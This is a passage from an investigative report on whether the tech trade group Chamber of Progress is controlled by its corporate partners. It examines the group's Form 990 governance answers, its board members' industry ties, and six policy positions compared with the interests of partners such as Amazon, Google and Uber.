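- **Formal control:** Can partners appoint directors or approve decisions?
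- **Financial dependence:** Could the group afford to lose its partners?
- **Agreement in practice:** Does the group ever take positions that cost its partners something?

### Formal control

Form 990 includes a section on governance. The group gave these answers for 2022:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the organization have members? | Yes |
| Can anyone besides the board elect or appoint directors? | No |
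| Does anyone besides the board have to approve governance decisions? | No |
| How many voting directors are there? | 5 |
| How many of them are independent? | 4 |
| Is there a written conflict-of-interest policy? | Yes |
| Did an independent accountant audit the financial statements? | No |
| Did independent people approve the chief executive's pay, using comparisons and keeping a record? | No |

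The answers on appointments and approvals are the best evidence for the group's claim. They cover any outside company, whatever the group calls it, and an officer has to sign the return under penalty of perjury. But "governance decisions" are decisions such as removing directors or dissolving the organization. The form has no question about who decides whether to oppose a bill, so on that point the return contains only the group's own statement.

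The group's answer about members is odd. The IRS counts a company as a member only if it has a right to take part in governance or to receive some of the organization's income or assets. Since the group reported no outside governance rights, its members should be entitled to a share of surplus dues or of any assets left if the group closes. That share could be valuable, given the size of the group's reserve.

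More likely, the group answered yes only because it has partners. The form asks organizations with members to describe those members' rights, and the group instead stated that its partners have no vote. The bylaws should show whether that is true.

These answers are for 2022 only. The 2023 and 2024 returns, which ProPublica links to, answer the same questions and would show any change.

### Who sits on the board

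The five directors in 2022 were Kovacevich, Maura Corbett (secretary), Julie Samuels (treasurer), Randall Rothenberg and Hillary Brill. The same people appear on the 2023 and 2024 returns, and the group paid only Kovacevich. The 2021 return lists just Kovacevich, Corbett and Samuels.

The group's 2021 Form 990 doesn't list Marvin Ammori as a director, although Axios reported at the launch that he was on the board. Ammori was then chief legal officer of the cryptocurrency company Uniswap and had been a legal adviser to Google and Apple. The form must list everyone who was a director at any time in the year, so either he never formally took the seat or the group left him off.

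None of the four outside directors appears to have been an employee of a partner company while on the board, which fits the launch promise. However, their work has brought them close to the partners:

- **Maura Corbett** founded Glen Echo Group, a public relations firm. *Glen Echo Group*, an undated profile in the industry directory O'Dwyer's, lists Amazon and Google among its clients. It mentions a 2022 award, so the list probably overlaps with her time on the board.
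- **Julie Samuels** runs Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology industry. Its members included Facebook, Google and Uber in 2021, according to City & State (2021). She left and later returned, so she wasn't in charge for much of 2022. The current leadership list published by Tech:NYC includes executives from Google, Meta and Uber.
- **Randall Rothenberg** led the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising industry's trade group, from 2007 to 2020 and then became its executive chair. On his website, Rothenberg names Google, Meta and Uber among its members. IAB (2025) still listed him as an ex-officio member of its board, which also included executives from Amazon, Google, Meta and Uber.
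- **Hillary Brill** runs HTB Strategies, a consulting firm whose clients include Fortune 500 technology companies, according to Georgetown Law, where she teaches. The page doesn't name them. She previously headed the Washington office of eBay and PayPal.

Samuels has the most direct connection, because executives of partner companies help lead the organization that employs her. Corbett's firm earned fees from two partners, but nothing shows that either company told her how to act as a director.

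The board may have changed since 2024. SpectrumX's biography of Maura Colleton Corbett, which dates from 2025 or later, still describes her as a director. Rothenberg's website lists the group among boards he has "served on," which could mean he has left. The 2025 return should list everyone who served that year.

### What "independent" means on the form

"Four of five independent" sounds like a statement about the partners, but it isn't one. The IRS test is mainly about whether directors have a financial relationship with the organization itself. A director is independent if all of these were true throughout the year:

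- The organization didn't pay the director as an officer or employee, and nobody else paid the director for work there in a way the form requires it to report.
- The director didn't earn more than $10,000 from it as a contractor, apart from reasonable pay for serving on the board.
- Neither the director nor a family member had a transaction with it large enough to require reporting.
- Neither had a comparable transaction with a related organization.

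A director who works for a funder can still count as independent under the test. A donor can too, however large the gift. For example, an Amazon vice president could sit on the board and count as independent, as long as Amazon wasn't paying for that board service. Organizations can't substitute a stricter definition, according to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI*.

The group said on its return that no outside organization paid its directors or the staff it listed for their work at the group. It also reported no business dealings with its directors that required disclosure, so it probably didn't give Corbett's firm a large contract that year.

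### How much the board can supervise

The outside directors each spent an average of 0.25 hours a week on the group in 2022, or about 13 hours a year. That is enough for a few meetings but not for reviewing most policy positions. Kovacevich and his staff almost certainly decide those positions, so the question is mostly whether partners influence them.

The conflict-of-interest policy has a similar limit, because it doesn't clearly require a director whose firm works for Google to stay out of a discussion about an antitrust bill. It calls for staff and directors to disclose outside business interests, and the group said it monitors compliance. But its procedure for handling conflicts is written for contracts and similar deals. When a transaction involves a conflict, the directors without a stake in it vote on whether it is fair and in the group's interest.

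Under the policy, a "board chairperson" also decides who investigates a conflict, but the return doesn't identify the chairperson. If Kovacevich chairs the board, he might decide who investigates his own conflicts.

The lack of an audit is notable for an organization that took in $29.9 million that year. An audit wouldn't show who sets policy, but an outside accountant would probably have looked at the terms on which the largest partners paid. The answer on Kovacevich's pay also suggests that the board exercises little oversight.

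### Financial dependence

Partners pay nearly all of the group's income, so threatening to leave could work as a veto even without a vote. The strength of that threat depends on how much each partner pays, which the group doesn't disclose. The group's reserve of about 1.7 years' spending would give it time to adjust if a large partner left.

One test is to compare when partners left with when the group took its positions. If a company left soon after the group opposed it, that would be good evidence that the group was willing to lose money over a disagreement. It would also show the remaining partners' leverage. Archived copies of the Partners page can narrow down when a company left, but not why.

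### The leaked Google email

Politico reported in April 2021 on a leaked email in which a Google public affairs employee asked colleagues to help find candidates for a job at Chamber of Progress. The employee wrote that Google was in "regular communication" with the group, and Politico called the relationship "fairly cozy."

The email shows that Google helped the group with recruiting about a month after its launch. It doesn't show that Google chose the person hired or had a say in policy. Trade groups are normally in regular contact with the companies that fund them, and Kovacevich had worked at Google for 12 years. Still, a company without a vote can have other ways to influence a group.

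### Testing the claim against the group's positions

The table compares six of the group's positions with what its partners wanted. The last column separates confirmed partners from likely ones.

| Issue | Group's position | Partners' positions or interests | Were they partners then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon union vote in Alabama, 2021 | Welcomed the union's defeat | Amazon opposed the union | Yes |
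| Gig-worker classification, 2021 | Against making drivers employees | Uber, DoorDash and Instacart agreed | Yes, from the launch |
| Corporate tax, 2021 | For an increase | Amazon supported an increase, though it would cost profitable partners money | Yes |
| Ticket resale, 2023–24 | Against two bills to restrict it | StubHub runs a resale marketplace | StubHub was in 2021, later years unconfirmed |
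| SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Google and Meta opposed it | Google very likely, Meta unconfirmed |
| App-store age checks, 2025 | Critical of a Texas law | Meta favored such laws, Apple and Google opposed them | Google yes, Apple likely, Meta unconfirmed |

**The Amazon union vote** is the hardest case for the group. In April 2021, less than two weeks after the group's launch, workers at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama voted against joining a union. According to InfluenceWatch, the group posted on Twitter that the result showed workers were satisfied, then deleted the post. The union had accused Amazon of intimidating workers, which Amazon denied. Kovacevich said that "partisans and union activists" were projecting "their own agendas" onto the vote.

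The dispute directly concerned one partner, and the group took that partner's side. A desire to appeal to Democrats doesn't explain the group's position well, since President Biden had publicly supported the workers' right to organize.

**Gig work** is a more ambiguous test. In early March 2021, Kovacevich wrote a blog post celebrating Proposition 22 and blaming "purists within organized labor" for AB5, the California law that had made many contractors employees. He also dismissed criticism of the $200 million that gig companies had spent on Proposition 22. Uber, DoorDash and Instacart were all partners when the group launched later that month.

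InfluenceWatch says the group supported Proposition 22, but voters approved it in November 2020, the month Kovacevich founded the group. He was therefore defending a measure that had already passed. The companies may have bought his support, or they may have joined because he already agreed with them.

The group's position on **ticket resale** also fits the interests of a partner, StubHub. The group opposed the Fans First Act, a federal ticketing bill, in December 2023 and a Maryland bill in March 2024. Musicians and independent venues supported both bills, which sought to restrict resale practices. The group called part of the federal bill a "sweetheart deal" for Ticketmaster, a StubHub competitor. That could be a sincere argument about competition, but StubHub would also want the group to make it.

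The group's support for a higher corporate tax is the best candidate for a position against its partners' interests. In April 2021 it backed an increase to help pay for Biden's infrastructure plan. But Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had endorsed an increase about a week earlier, so the group wasn't defying Amazon, one of its best-known partners. Stating its support also cost the group little, and no available record shows it spending anything close to the estimated $4 million it put into ads against the 2022 antitrust bill.

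A group can share a position with its corporate partners for several reasons. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. A center-left group could have reached the same view without hearing from either company.

**App-store age checks** divided the large platforms. Meta wanted Apple and Google to verify users' ages in their app stores, and both companies objected. When Texas adopted this requirement in May 2025, Kathleen Farley, the group's vice president of litigation, told Reuters that the law would likely face a First Amendment challenge. Her criticism favors Apple and Google, though it is not a formal position.

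This is weak evidence of independence, even though the group appears to have defied a partner. The group could have followed the partners that pay more, and Meta may not have been a partner by then. Reuters described the group as backed by Apple and Alphabet, without naming Meta as a backer.

### What would be stronger evidence

Agreement between Chamber of Progress and its partners doesn't prove that they control it, because companies fund groups that already share their views. Kovacevich may also have come to share many of Google's opinions during his long career there. Showing control would require evidence that a partner changed what the group did, such as an email asking it to drop a position or a contract that made payment depend on one.

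Some of that evidence could be in public records. State open-records laws can cover lobbyists' emails with state agencies and, in some states, with legislators. Those emails might show a partner and the group coordinating, though not their private discussions.

The best evidence of independence would be the group spending serious money or staff time on a position that went against the shared interests of its largest partners, and that those companies openly opposed while paying dues. A press statement wouldn't be enough. None of the six cases meets that standard.

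### The critics and the group's defenders

Critics called Chamber of Progress a front group from the start. Sarah Miller of the American Economic Liberties Project, which wants to break up large technology companies, called it "kind of an astroturf group" in an April 2021 Mother Jones article. Astroturfing means passing off a corporate campaign as a grassroots movement. Jane Chung of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said Chamber of Progress used progressive slogans to advance corporate interests. Some conservatives agreed. Mike Davis of the Internet Accountability Project told The Washington Times that Democrats should refuse to meet with the group.

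The Revolving Door Project argued in 2024 that the group's goal was to turn Silicon Valley's preferences into the Democratic platform. The project's evidence was mostly Kovacevich's career, his donations to Republicans and his attacks on the party's left after the 2024 election. None of these critics produced a document showing a partner directing the group's policy.

The group mainly replies to critics by saying that its partners have no vote. Kovacevich has also said that the group cares about progressive goals but is "not reflexively anti-business," and supports sensible rules for the industry. Its defenders include Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat from the pro-business New Democrat Coalition, who welcomed the group in its launch announcement. His support shows that some Democrats wanted such a group, but he didn't vouch for how it makes decisions.

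Chamber of Progress is a trade association funded by companies, and it mostly argues for policies they like, whether or not they vote on them. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who sponsored the 2022 antitrust bill, called it "the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce." Her criticism is narrower than "front group" and fits the records better. "Front group" is a poor description if it means an organization that hides its backers, because Chamber of Progress has named its partners since its launch.
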